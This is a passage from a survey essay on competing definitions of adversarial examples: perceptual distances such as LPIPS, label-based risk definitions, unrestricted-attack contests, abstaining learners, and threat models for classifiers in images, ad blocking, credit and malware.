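| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

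The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all four attacks on it. L∞ training fails this test almost completely, while perceptual training does slightly better than training on the four attacks directly. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a fifth attack added, the best perceptually trained network scored 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for L2 training and 0.5 per cent for L∞ training.

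This is the best evidence that a perceptual definition captures something the norm ball misses, because robustness carried over to kinds of change not used in training. But the AlexNet version lost 23 points of accuracy on unmodified images, and perceptual training was much weaker than L∞ training against L∞ attacks. Hardly any robustness remains inside the LPIPS ball itself, where the Lagrangian attack left the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8 per cent accuracy and the best ImageNet network with 2.4 per cent. Either the ball contains a great many invisible attacks that no known training can handle, or it also contains some visible ones.

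### Combined attacks and learned sets

A perturbation set can also combine several kinds of small change. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, define a threat model as a function that takes a set of images and returns the set of images the attacker may make from them. Because the input and output are both sets, these functions can be applied in sequence. The attacker might first add noise of up to 8/255 and then shift each pixel's position by up to 1.6 pixels. They prove that, for an image with both smooth and high-contrast regions, the combination can produce images that neither change can produce alone. Noise works well on smooth regions, while shifting works well at edges, where a pixel can take on its neighbour's very different value.

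They score the resulting images with LPIPS and SSIM. Against a network trained on both kinds of change, noise alone reduced accuracy to 36.09 per cent. When they also let pixels move by up to 0.4 of a pixel, accuracy fell to 22.81 per cent and the images were closer to the originals on both measures. An attacker limited to noise therefore caused more visible damage than necessary. However, the attack model still limits noise and movement, and the perceptual scores are used only to check the result.

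Some changes are hard to write down at all. What formula covers every way the light in a room can vary? Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set from pairs of examples, each consisting of an original and a changed version. A generator network g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed image. The perturbation set is

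S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This approach again uses a norm ball, but applies it to the code z that describes the change, so the pixels can change as much as the generator allows. Existing tools still work. PGD can search over z, and randomised smoothing can certify that no code within some radius changes the prediction.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. The "necessary subset" test requires that S(x) contain a close approximation of each real changed image. The "sufficient likelihood" test requires that codes drawn at random have a good chance of producing such images. They prove that their training method, a conditional variational autoencoder, satisfies both if it fits the data well enough. The first test catches only sets that are too small, since the set of all possible images would pass it. The second gives some protection against sets that are too large, because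 a generator that spreads its output over all images assigns each real change a tiny probability.

They trained one generator on 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and pixelation. At the median code size, a classifier with standard training was 17.8 per cent accurate under attack, while one trained on attacks from the learned set was 66.1 per cent accurate. On clean images, their accuracies were 95.2 and 94.6 per cent respectively. Another generator learned lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Adversarial training raised accuracy at labelling the materials in a scene from 27.1 to 35.4 per cent under the largest lighting attack. The learned sets include visible changes, such as fog. They replace imperceptibility with similarity to a collection of examples, which is easier to define exactly but depends on who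 collected them.

### The observer's own distance

An earlier definition put the observer directly into the mathematics. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, split the observer, whom they call the oracle, into two stages. First the oracle extracts features g₂(x) from the input, and then it assigns a label f₂(x) on the basis of those features. An adversarial example for a classifier f₁ is an x′ such that

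f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ, and f₂(x) = f₂(x′)

where d₂ is distance in the oracle's own feature space. The last condition removes the worry that the right answer might have changed, because the definition demands that it has not.

Apart from some technical exceptions, they prove that a classifier is robust in this sense exactly when any two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. A single unnecessary feature therefore ruins robustness. If the classifier relies on a feature that the oracle ignores, an attacker can change that feature as much as needed without increasing the distance d₂. This explains how a very accurate model can still be fragile.

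It is less useful for testing, because someone has to supply d₂ and g₂. This is feasible for malware, since the file can be run in a virtual machine to see whether it does harm. For pictures the oracle is a person, and Wang and colleagues concede that d₂ is then usually hard to write down. LPIPS can be read as a later attempt to supply it.

### Attacking the measure

A learned distance is a neural network, so attackers can fool it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates this for LPIPS with two attacks. The first looked for images that look completely different from the original but that LPIPS scores as close to it, and succeeded on a sample of 30 photographs. The second made changes that were small both to the eye and in L2 distance, yet raised the LPIPS distance to between 1.7 and 3.1 times the average distance between unrelated images in the dataset, depending on the network behind the metric. An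 LPIPS ball can therefore include images that look nothing like the original and leave out images that look almost the same. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds a similar weakness in a range of metrics. Small perturbations often change which image a metric rates as more similar, while human opinion stays the same.

Researchers have responded by making the metric harder to attack. E-LPIPS averages the distance over many random transformations of both images, so an attacker has to fool all of them at once. The first attack could move images only about a fifth as far in L2 distance under E-LPIPS as under LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) builds the distance on adversarially trained features. Both help, but adversarial training needs its own perturbation set, so a metric trained to resist perturbations within a norm ball still depends on the set it was supposed to replace.

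Another reply is that the metric only has to be good enough for the search at hand. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study included images from their own two attacks, which push directly against the LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still tracked what people saw. The weakness also doesn't make the definition vague, because once someone publishes the network's weights and the threshold, any computer can decide whether an image is inside the ball. By the three tests from the first section, the LPIPS ball is formal but, like the norm ball, has a problem with faithfulness.

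### Shifting what people see

Human perception is not a fixed standard either. Elsayed and colleagues built images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is visible. The 38 participants each saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels such as cat and dog. As a control, the experimenters flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it contained the same amount of noise but no longer matched the picture.

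Most people did worse on the attack images than on the control images: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. People might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's label more often than chance. People were generally not fooled when they had unlimited time.

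Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, between 2 and 16 on the same scale. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed something else, and the other version carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. Across three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people chose the image that the networks favoured between 3 and 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the size of the change.

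Researchers disagree about whether people and networks respond to the same thing. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often predict which label a machine will give to a strange image. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement is weak, reflects educated guesses from features such as colour, and falls to near chance once the experimenter controls the choice of images and answers. This dispute mostly concerns conspicuous images, so it bears less on the subtle changes that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

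Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found the largest effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks to alter images, showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Changes made with a standard network barely affected people's answers. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

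These images have 150,528 values each, far more than CIFAR-10 images, for which the usual budget is 0.5. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people withstand random changes of this size.

The results of Gaziv and colleagues count more against large norm balls than against a perceptual definition. If people label an image "dog" and its perturbed version "frog", they can tell the two apart, so a perceptual attack model would forbid the change. The same is largely true of the visible perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues, who argue against defining adversarial examples as imperceptible because no adversarial example could then fool a human.

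The subtle effects are harder to reconcile with the perceptual view. By the forced-choice formula, a preference 6 percentage points above chance corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, far below the 75 per cent criterion. So a change can make a picture look more like a cat by less than a just-noticeable amount and still sway a few choices. A defender of the view can answer that d′ always depends on the question people are asked. They may easily see that two pictures differ but hardly sense which is more like a cat. The definition still works if the question is specified, but somebody must then justify the choice of threshold.

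### From a cat to a dog in unnoticeable steps

Imperceptibility also has a logical problem that better measurement cannot remove. If image A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, A may still look different from C, because small differences add up. Sharing a label does carry over, so if A has the same label as B, and B has the same label as C, then A and C have the same label.

Suppose someone demands that a classifier f never change its answer when an image changes unnoticeably, for any image whatsoever. Take a photograph x₀ of a cat and a photograph x₂₅₅ of a dog, of the same size, with values stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The proof takes three steps:

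1. For each k from 1 to 254, let xₖ be the blend that lies k/255 of the way from the cat to the dog, rounded to whole numbers. No value differs by more than 255 between the two photographs, so no value changes by more than 1 between xₖ and xₖ₊₁.
2. If a change of one brightness step is unnoticeable, the demand requires f(xₖ) = f(xₖ₊₁) for every k.
3. Hence f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x₂₅₅), and f gives the cat and the dog the same label.

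The two photographs were arbitrary, so f gives every image the same label. Any classifier that uses at least two labels must therefore violate the demand somewhere. If one brightness step were visible on some screen, a finer scale with more steps would give the same result. The argument also works for norm balls, since an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per step can get from any image to any other in at most 32 steps. It works for LPIPS too, because small changes in the pixels cause only small changes in φ. Even a perfect human labeller would fail the test, since anyone who labels the whole sequence has to switch from "cat" to something else. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer passes, and Wang and colleagues call such a classifier useless.

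One way out is to impose the requirement only around natural inputs, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. Their attacker makes a single unnoticeable change to a natural image. Blends halfway between a cat and a dog are not natural photographs, so f may switch labels there. This works if no image is within one unnoticeable change of both a natural cat and a natural dog, which depends on how far apart the classes are. The norm-ball game already has this restriction, because it draws x from ordinary data. The resulting guarantee is narrower than it seems. It does not cover someone who uploads a halfway blend or photographs an ambiguous object, and a deployed classifier cannot check whether the image it has received has a natural original nearby.

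The other option is to let the classifier abstain. The attacker now wins only by obtaining a wrong label, and "don't know" does not count as one. Along the sequence from cat to dog, f can answer "cat", then abstain, then answer "dog". If the abstaining stretch is wider than one unnoticeable step, no unnoticeable change turns one label directly into another. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that resists unfamiliar attacks by rejecting some inputs. However, a classifier that always abstained would never lose, so the rules must also penalize abstaining on ordinary photographs. An attacker may then settle for pushing such photographs into the region where the classifier abstains.

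### Loan applications

Outside images and sound, it is often unclear what "imperceptible" should mean. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer who enters false information in a loan application so that a model will approve it. Anyone who could compare the true form with the false one would spot a single altered digit, but a bank employee has only the false one and could not find the change by looking more closely.

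Ballet and colleagues therefore redefine an imperceptible change as one that avoids the fields an expert would check. An expert examines income closely but might pay little attention to the number of pets. Ballet and colleagues measure perceptibility as ‖r ⊙ v‖, where r lists the change to each field, v lists how important each field is to the expert, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The altered form must also remain coherent, with no negative ages.

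Their attack minimises this weighted size while pushing the model towards the other decision. It succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on three of four credit datasets and 86 per cent of the time on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but smaller once weighted by importance. On the Australian credit data, even the weighted change was about four times the typical distance between an applicant and the most similar other applicant, so it is hard to call the change small by either measure.

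Ballet and colleagues set the weights without an expert. They used each field's correlation with the outcome as a guess at what an expert would consider important, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible. The formula is as exact as a norm, but it is meant to capture whether a lie would pass inspection. That depends on what the bank verifies and what the applicant can plausibly claim, neither of which psychophysics can measure.

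## The view that the correct label, not distance, should define an attack

A bank that approves a bad loan loses money whether the applicant falsified one field or ten. Some researchers therefore define an attack by the mistake it causes. On this view, any input counts as an attack if the model's answer differs from the correct answer for that input. The attacker may still be limited in how much they can change an input, but closeness to the original no longer determines the correct answer.

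### Three definitions of success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Let h be the classifier and c the true labelling, the function that gives the correct answer for every input. The attacker replaces x with some x′ at most a distance r away. The definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with:

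- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer has changed, whether or not either answer is right.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the original's correct label.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the new input's own correct label, so x′ lies in the region where the classifier is wrong.

Under each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a random x has a successful x′ within reach. The game in the first section uses the corrupted-instance definition, because the attacker wins by getting any answer other than the original input's label.

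All three definitions agree if the classifier is correct on every original input and nearby inputs always share a correct label. The necessary-condition argument for the norm ball also depends on the second condition.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when that premise fails. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the correct label be 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.2. The interval has length 2, so each risk is half the total length of the starting points from which an attack succeeds.

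| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (threshold at 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The attacker can change the perfect classifier's prediction for any x between −0.2 and 0.2 by pushing x across the threshold. This interval has length 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.20. But the correct label also changes at the threshold, so the classifier is right about every x′ and its error-region risk is zero.

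A classifier with its threshold at 0.1 is wrong between 0 and 0.1. The attacker can change its prediction from any point between −0.1 and 0.3, an interval that again has length 0.4, and the corrupted-instance definition gives the same interval. Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds from any point within 0.2 of where the classifier is wrong. This interval runs from −0.2 to 0.3, and the risk is 0.25.

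The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore assign the same risk to a perfect classifier and to a faulty one whose threshold is off by no more than the attacker's budget. A larger error raises the corrupted-instance risk but not the prediction-change risk, which is zero for a classifier that gives every input the same label.

The error-region definition can also assign a high risk to a nearly perfect classifier. With its threshold at 0.001, a classifier errs on one input in 2,000, yet its error-region risk is 0.2005, because the attacker can reach the misclassified inputs from about a fifth of all inputs. In this example, the risk jumps from 0 to 0.20 as soon as the threshold moves at all. Some of these attacks also change the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues mention a stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues, which requires the classifier's answer to differ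 from both c(x) and c(x′) and subtracts the ordinary error. This gives 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for the threshold at 0.1 and 0 for the perfect classifier.

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can also make a classifier look harder to fool than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where the correct label is 1 only if every bit in a certain group is 1. Suppose the group has 10 bits, but the classifier outputs 1 only if those 10 and 90 others are all 1. To change its output from 0 to 1, an attacker has to switch on every zero among the 100 bits, about 50 on average. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to switch on the zeros in the true group, about five on average, because the correct label is then 1 and the classifier still outputs 0. The two definitions therefore make the classifier look about ten times harder to fool than it is. FIND-S, a textbook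 learning algorithm, produces overcautious classifiers like this one for many simple rules.

Comparison with the original input's label is still the most widely accepted definition, according to Mu and Lim's *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), although they see no agreement on which measure truly represents robustness. They also ask whether the original is the adversarial example when a model misclassifies it but classifies a close neighbour correctly. The error-region definition avoids this problem because it counts whichever input the model gets wrong as the error.

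### Unrestricted adversarial examples

If the correct label alone determines what counts as a mistake, the attacker doesn't need an original image to alter. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) proposed attacks that create images from scratch and called the results unrestricted adversarial examples.

Without a perturbation budget, the error-region risk is 0 for a classifier that never errs and 1 for every other classifier, because the attacker can submit the same known error every time. A pass-or-fail test like this is useful only if some classifier has a chance of passing. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest that gave defenders that chance by setting a very easy task and letting models abstain.

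The model had to decide whether an image was an unambiguous picture of a bird or of a bicycle. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can reliably answer it for any image and standard classifiers can score perfectly on ordinary test photographs. Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could take new photographs, render 3D models, make composites or use a generative model. To help the defenders, the organisers would discard any ambiguous image, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

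At least three people would judge whether each attack image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, marking each answer as definite or a best guess. To mark an answer as definite, a rater also had to be confident that no other rater would answer the opposite. The image would count only if every rater answered "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The object shown also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half the picture.

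The prize rules were as follows:

- Defenders had to publish their code and models. A model could abstain on up to 20 per cent of a private set of clean pictures and had to label the rest correctly. It also had to withstand every attack submitted so far.
- On attack images a model could abstain as often as it liked, but one confident mistake broke it.
- Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days with a bounty on it. The other half was for attackers, who would win small prizes for breaking defences.
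- Each team could submit only ten attacks a day, because people had to judge them.
- Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found an image ambiguous. The board could overrule the raters, and it would recheck every rejected attack before awarding the main prize.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that made small changes to pixels and one that shifted and rotated the picture. According to the leaderboard on GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6 and 4.0 per cent against the pixel attacks. An entry from December 2019 by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent against all three attacks. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's page still describes the contest as yet to begin, and the code last changed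 on 17 September 2020, according to the project's listing on Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

A perfect warm-up score was weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues completely stopped both pixel attacks with a deliberately uninteresting defence that added random noise to the image and hid the model's confidence. Only attackers who could adapt to each defence would have exposed such tricks, and the full contest was meant to allow this.

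*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes another unrestricted contest, which did run, with about a hundred teams and 3,007 submissions. Only attackers competed, altering photographs to fool classifiers that the organisers had chosen. In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether its meaning had changed, and rated its quality.

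The winning team used an ordinary L∞ perturbation, trying budgets between 4 and 64 on the 0–255 scale and keeping the smallest that seemed likely to work. This is weak evidence that attackers gain little from their freedom, because the scoring favoured images that resembled the originals. In the earlier rounds, Chen and colleagues deducted points for LPIPS distance, mainly to stop teams from submitting pictures they had found online. Under the label-based definition, such a picture is a valid attack if the model misclassifies it, so the contest tested a narrower kind of attack.

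### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the attack model altogether. The attacker may submit anything, and the classifier may decline to answer. Their setting, for problems with two labels, works like this:

1. The learner receives n training examples from a distribution P, with labels from an unknown true function f, and trains a classifier h.
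2. Chance supplies n clean test inputs from P. An attacker who knows h, f and the learning algorithm replaces as many of them as desired with arbitrary inputs.
3. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and chooses a set S of inputs to answer. It uses h on S and rejects everything else.

An error is a test input in S that h labels wrongly. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, errors make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and S leaves out at most a share ε* of the clean inputs, where

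ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the learner picks h. It measures the flexibility of the class and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The algorithm, Rejectron, searches the same class as h for a classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε* of the test batch, counting only disagreements on inputs it has not yet rejected. It then rejects every test input on which the two classifiers disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

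This works because the true function f is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h still made too many mistakes on accepted inputs, f would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron accepts most clean inputs because it never rejects a training example, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution.

The learner needs to see the whole test batch because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it a thousand times. A classifier that considers inputs one at a time will get it wrong every time. With the whole batch, the learner can detect that the repeated inputs form a suspiciously dense cluster.

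### The price of the guarantee

The guarantee requires the function f to belong to a known class with limited VC dimension and to stay the same between training and testing. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example of detecting illegal images, the law judges the image itself, so f stays the same unless the law changes. The learner must also have the test inputs in advance, and a way to find the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on any set of examples. If even the best function in the class errs at a rate η, no method can in general push errors and rejections below the order of √η, so an η of 1 per cent can mean something like 10 per cent errors and rejections.

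With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε* is about 6 per cent. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized images, d is 3,073, and with 50,000 training images the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. Reducing ε* to 10 per cent would take about 15 million training images and as many test inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving ε* takes four times the data, whereas halving the error bound in ordinary learning takes twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes of classifiers.

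The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how much of the test batch the learner rejects. The rejected share is at most ε* plus the share that the attacker changed, so if the attacker changed everything, the learner may reject everything and still satisfy the guarantee. That may be acceptable for a filter that passes doubtful images to a person, but it offers no protection against an attacker who only wants the system to stop working. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections may fall disproportionately on groups that are poorly represented in the training data.

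Computation is another obstacle, since finding the function with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete and efficient algorithms for some basic classes, including halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. These algorithms assume the training data has a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training data, then filters out test inputs where the fit might fail.

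The results are less encouraging for arbitrary training data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that learning is computationally no easier when the learner can only accept or reject an entire test set than when it can reject inputs one by one. An efficient method of either kind for halfspaces would also provide an efficient way to learn rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", which is a long-standing open problem.

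Klivans and colleagues avoided this problem for halfspaces. Learning with abstention becomes efficient if, before seeing the test inputs, the learner can query the correct labels of points it chooses. For images, this would require someone who can label any input the learner chooses.

### Who decides the correct label?

The main objection to the label-based view is that the correct label may be unknown for inputs unlike natural data. People agree about a clear photograph of a cat, but they may disagree about an image halfway between a cat and a dog, which may have no correct label. An attacker who can submit any input can submit ambiguous images like this one.

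Under the three tests from the first section, the problem with this view is that a computer cannot decide whether an attack has succeeded. It can easily decide whether an input is allowed, because attackers may submit anything. A human judge can decide whether the attack succeeded, but the outcome then depends on a judgement that nobody has written down. People can also misread altered images, as Elsayed and colleagues found when they showed viewers such images briefly.

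Human judges are also too slow to label the examples used in adversarial training, where the norm ball provides labels automatically. Even for testing, Brown and colleagues had to limit each team to ten images a day.

Careful human evaluation takes many hours. For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected 17,300 ratings of altered images from 346 people, who spent about 18 minutes each, or roughly 104 hours in total. They rated only how modified each image looked, and asking them what it showed would have taken more time.

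Diochnos and colleagues answer the objection by separating the definition of risk from its measurement. They keep the error-region definition and accept that the other two may serve as approximations when nobody can consult c. This reasonably answers the complaint about slowness, since a quantity can be well defined and still slow to measure. It is less convincing when an input has no correct label, because there is then nothing to compare the model's answer with.

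Brown and colleagues use a unanimity rule to limit the contest to images with an obvious label, and a model can abstain on the rest. They concede that this may work only for a limited set of unambiguous tasks. The rule also excludes many ordinary pictures, such as a bird half hidden by a branch, that a deployed classifier would still have to handle.

Another option, which Fazlija and colleagues take, is to define an image's correct label as the one human annotators choose most often. To qualify under their definition, an altered image must keep the original's label, and the model must get it wrong. People must also rate altered images as nearly as real as unaltered ones, which in the study meant an average difference of no more than 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2. None of the six attacks the researchers tested met this last condition.

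This makes the correct label a fact about a population, which researchers can estimate from a sample. But the definition treats a label that 51 per cent of people choose the same as one that everybody chooses, so it hides disagreement unless researchers report the split. The requirement that images look real also reintroduces imperceptibility, though without a fixed distance. If only the label mattered, a model that misclassified an obviously edited picture of a lizard would still have made a mistake.

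Researchers who need labels during training can estimate which changes preserve the correct label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) distinguishes changes that would alter the correct label from changes that would preserve it, and uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to steer its attacks towards the label-preserving ones. No person has to judge the images, but the labels are only as reliable as LPIPS, because the method relies on it to estimate which labels still hold.

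The objection is much weaker when a program can determine the correct label, as in the virtual-machine test for malware that Wang and colleagues describe, though each check still takes longer than subtracting two images.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the true function f to define an error and in their proof, but their algorithm, Rejectron, uses correct labels only for the training examples, so nobody has to judge the correct label of an attack input. Instead, they assume that f belongs to a known and fairly simple class. For photographs, nobody has written down a class that certainly contains the true labelling and is also small enough to make the guarantee useful.

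## The view that the attacker's aims and means should define an attack

The correct label determines whether a model has made a mistake, but not which mistakes an attacker can cause or would profit from. Security engineers normally start by asking what an attacker wants and can do, and Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers on adversarial examples to do the same. In their view, anyone who claims to make a system more secure should name at least one real system with a plausible attacker, and base their assumptions about the attacker's goals and abilities on that case.

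### Five constraints

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an input drawn from ordinary data and may alter it only in ways that a person cannot detect. They found no convincing real case of this.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker again receives an input, but may alter it in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a program that looks for copyrighted video. Odd cropping or a wide border is fine as long as people can still enjoy the match.
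- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that seems genuine to a person. People banned from a building may disguise themselves to get past a face-recognition camera, provided the guards notice nothing odd.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer's email still has to advertise the product, and malware still has to do its damage.
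- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold any object in front of its camera.

Only attackers who make indistinguishable or content-preserving changes start from an input they did not choose. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

The scenarios also differ in whose perception matters, and a single threshold for "imperceptible" would fit neither. The boxing fans are on the attacker's side and tolerate obvious changes. The guards are opponents, but they have never seen the attacker's undisguised face, so they cannot compare it with the disguised one.

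### Does any attacker need to be invisible?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers could make only changes that people couldn't notice, and found none. Many attackers would benefit from being harder to spot, because they could deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but they could still try a noticeable change if a subtler one failed.

In the most common story in the literature, an attacker alters a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars must in any case cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up. The reply is not quite complete, since road crews will replace a fallen sign sooner than one that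 looks normal. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen the attack, but the attacker does not have to be subtle.

They make a similar point about licence plates. A driver who subtly alters a plate to fool a traffic camera still has to worry about the people who review the photographs. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewers too.

A few months later, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered a better candidate in perceptual ad blockers, which find advertisements by their appearance. Some run a neural network on a screenshot of the web page. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual ad detectors and reported success rates of 100 per cent. Responding directly to Gilmer and colleagues, they call ad blocking a perfect example of the usual threat model. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network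 can download the model and study it in full. The advertising network has to get a particular advertisement through, cannot keep trying new ones until one gets past, and wants the user to notice nothing.

This case strongly supports assuming white-box access and a starting point that the attacker did not choose. It gives less support to requiring invisible changes, because the user never sees the original advertisement next to the altered one. A faint pattern across a picture of a shoe would do the advertiser little harm, even if a careful reader could see it. The attacker needs a change that preserves the content and doesn't look suspicious, and a small norm ball contains only some of these changes.

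Tramèr and colleagues also describe an attacker with a different aim. A Facebook user uploads an altered picture that makes the blocker mistake another user's neighbouring post for an advertisement and hide it. The attacker controls one part of the screenshot and causes an error in another, so a distance limit on the whole screenshot would describe this attacker poorly.

### The attacker who changes nothing

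An attacker can also submit an ordinary input unchanged and hope the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. They collected examples from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. These users had fooled the app with things like a granola bar and a traffic cone.

Robust accuracy counts errors on unmodified inputs, because leaving the input alone is one of the allowed changes. The test set attack, in which an attacker submits random test images until one is misclassified, matters when attackers have no better method. Many defences make it easier. The standard network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 4.8 per cent of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, while their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7 per cent. The attack would therefore take about 21 attempts on average against the standard network, but only about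 eight against the adversarially trained one.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a model that errs on a larger volume of the inputs available to an attacker should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate subsection of the same paper. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly, and also fool other models, and that their volume is usually irrelevant. The inputs that the fast gradient sign method produces have zero volume, yet they cause an error on most undefended models with very high probability.

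Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a share p of inputs comes from an attacker who always fools the standard network. Using the figures of Mądry and colleagues, the accuracies in per cent are

standard: 95.2(1 − p)

defended: 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

The defended network is better once attackers are present more than about 15 per cent of the time. The paper reproduces a similar comparison for another defence, which was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. But how often attackers are present depends on the choice of model, because more of them will come if they learn that a model fails every time.

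### Malware that still has to run

In some fields, researchers can write down most of what an attacker can do. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) does this for software by distinguishing two spaces. The problem space contains the real objects, such as Android apps, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier works with. A function φ maps an app z to its features φ(z), such as a list of ones and zeros that records which permissions, web addresses and components the app contains.

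An attack in the feature space looks for a change δ that makes φ(z) + δ seem harmless. But the attacker needs an actual app, and φ generally cannot be inverted to produce one. There may be no working app with those features. Adding code to produce one feature also adds others, because a call to a system function may need valid parameters and imported libraries. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so the attacker ends up with φ(z) + δ + η.

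They therefore define the attack in the problem space. The attacker looks for a sequence of edits T such that the classifier mislabels φ(T(z)), subject to four constraints that a researcher must state in advance:

- Available transformations: which edits the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but never removing it.
- Preserved semantics: the edited app must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a fixed suite of automated tests.
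- Plausibility: the edited app must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the edits must survive tools that involve no machine learning, such as a filter that deletes unused code.

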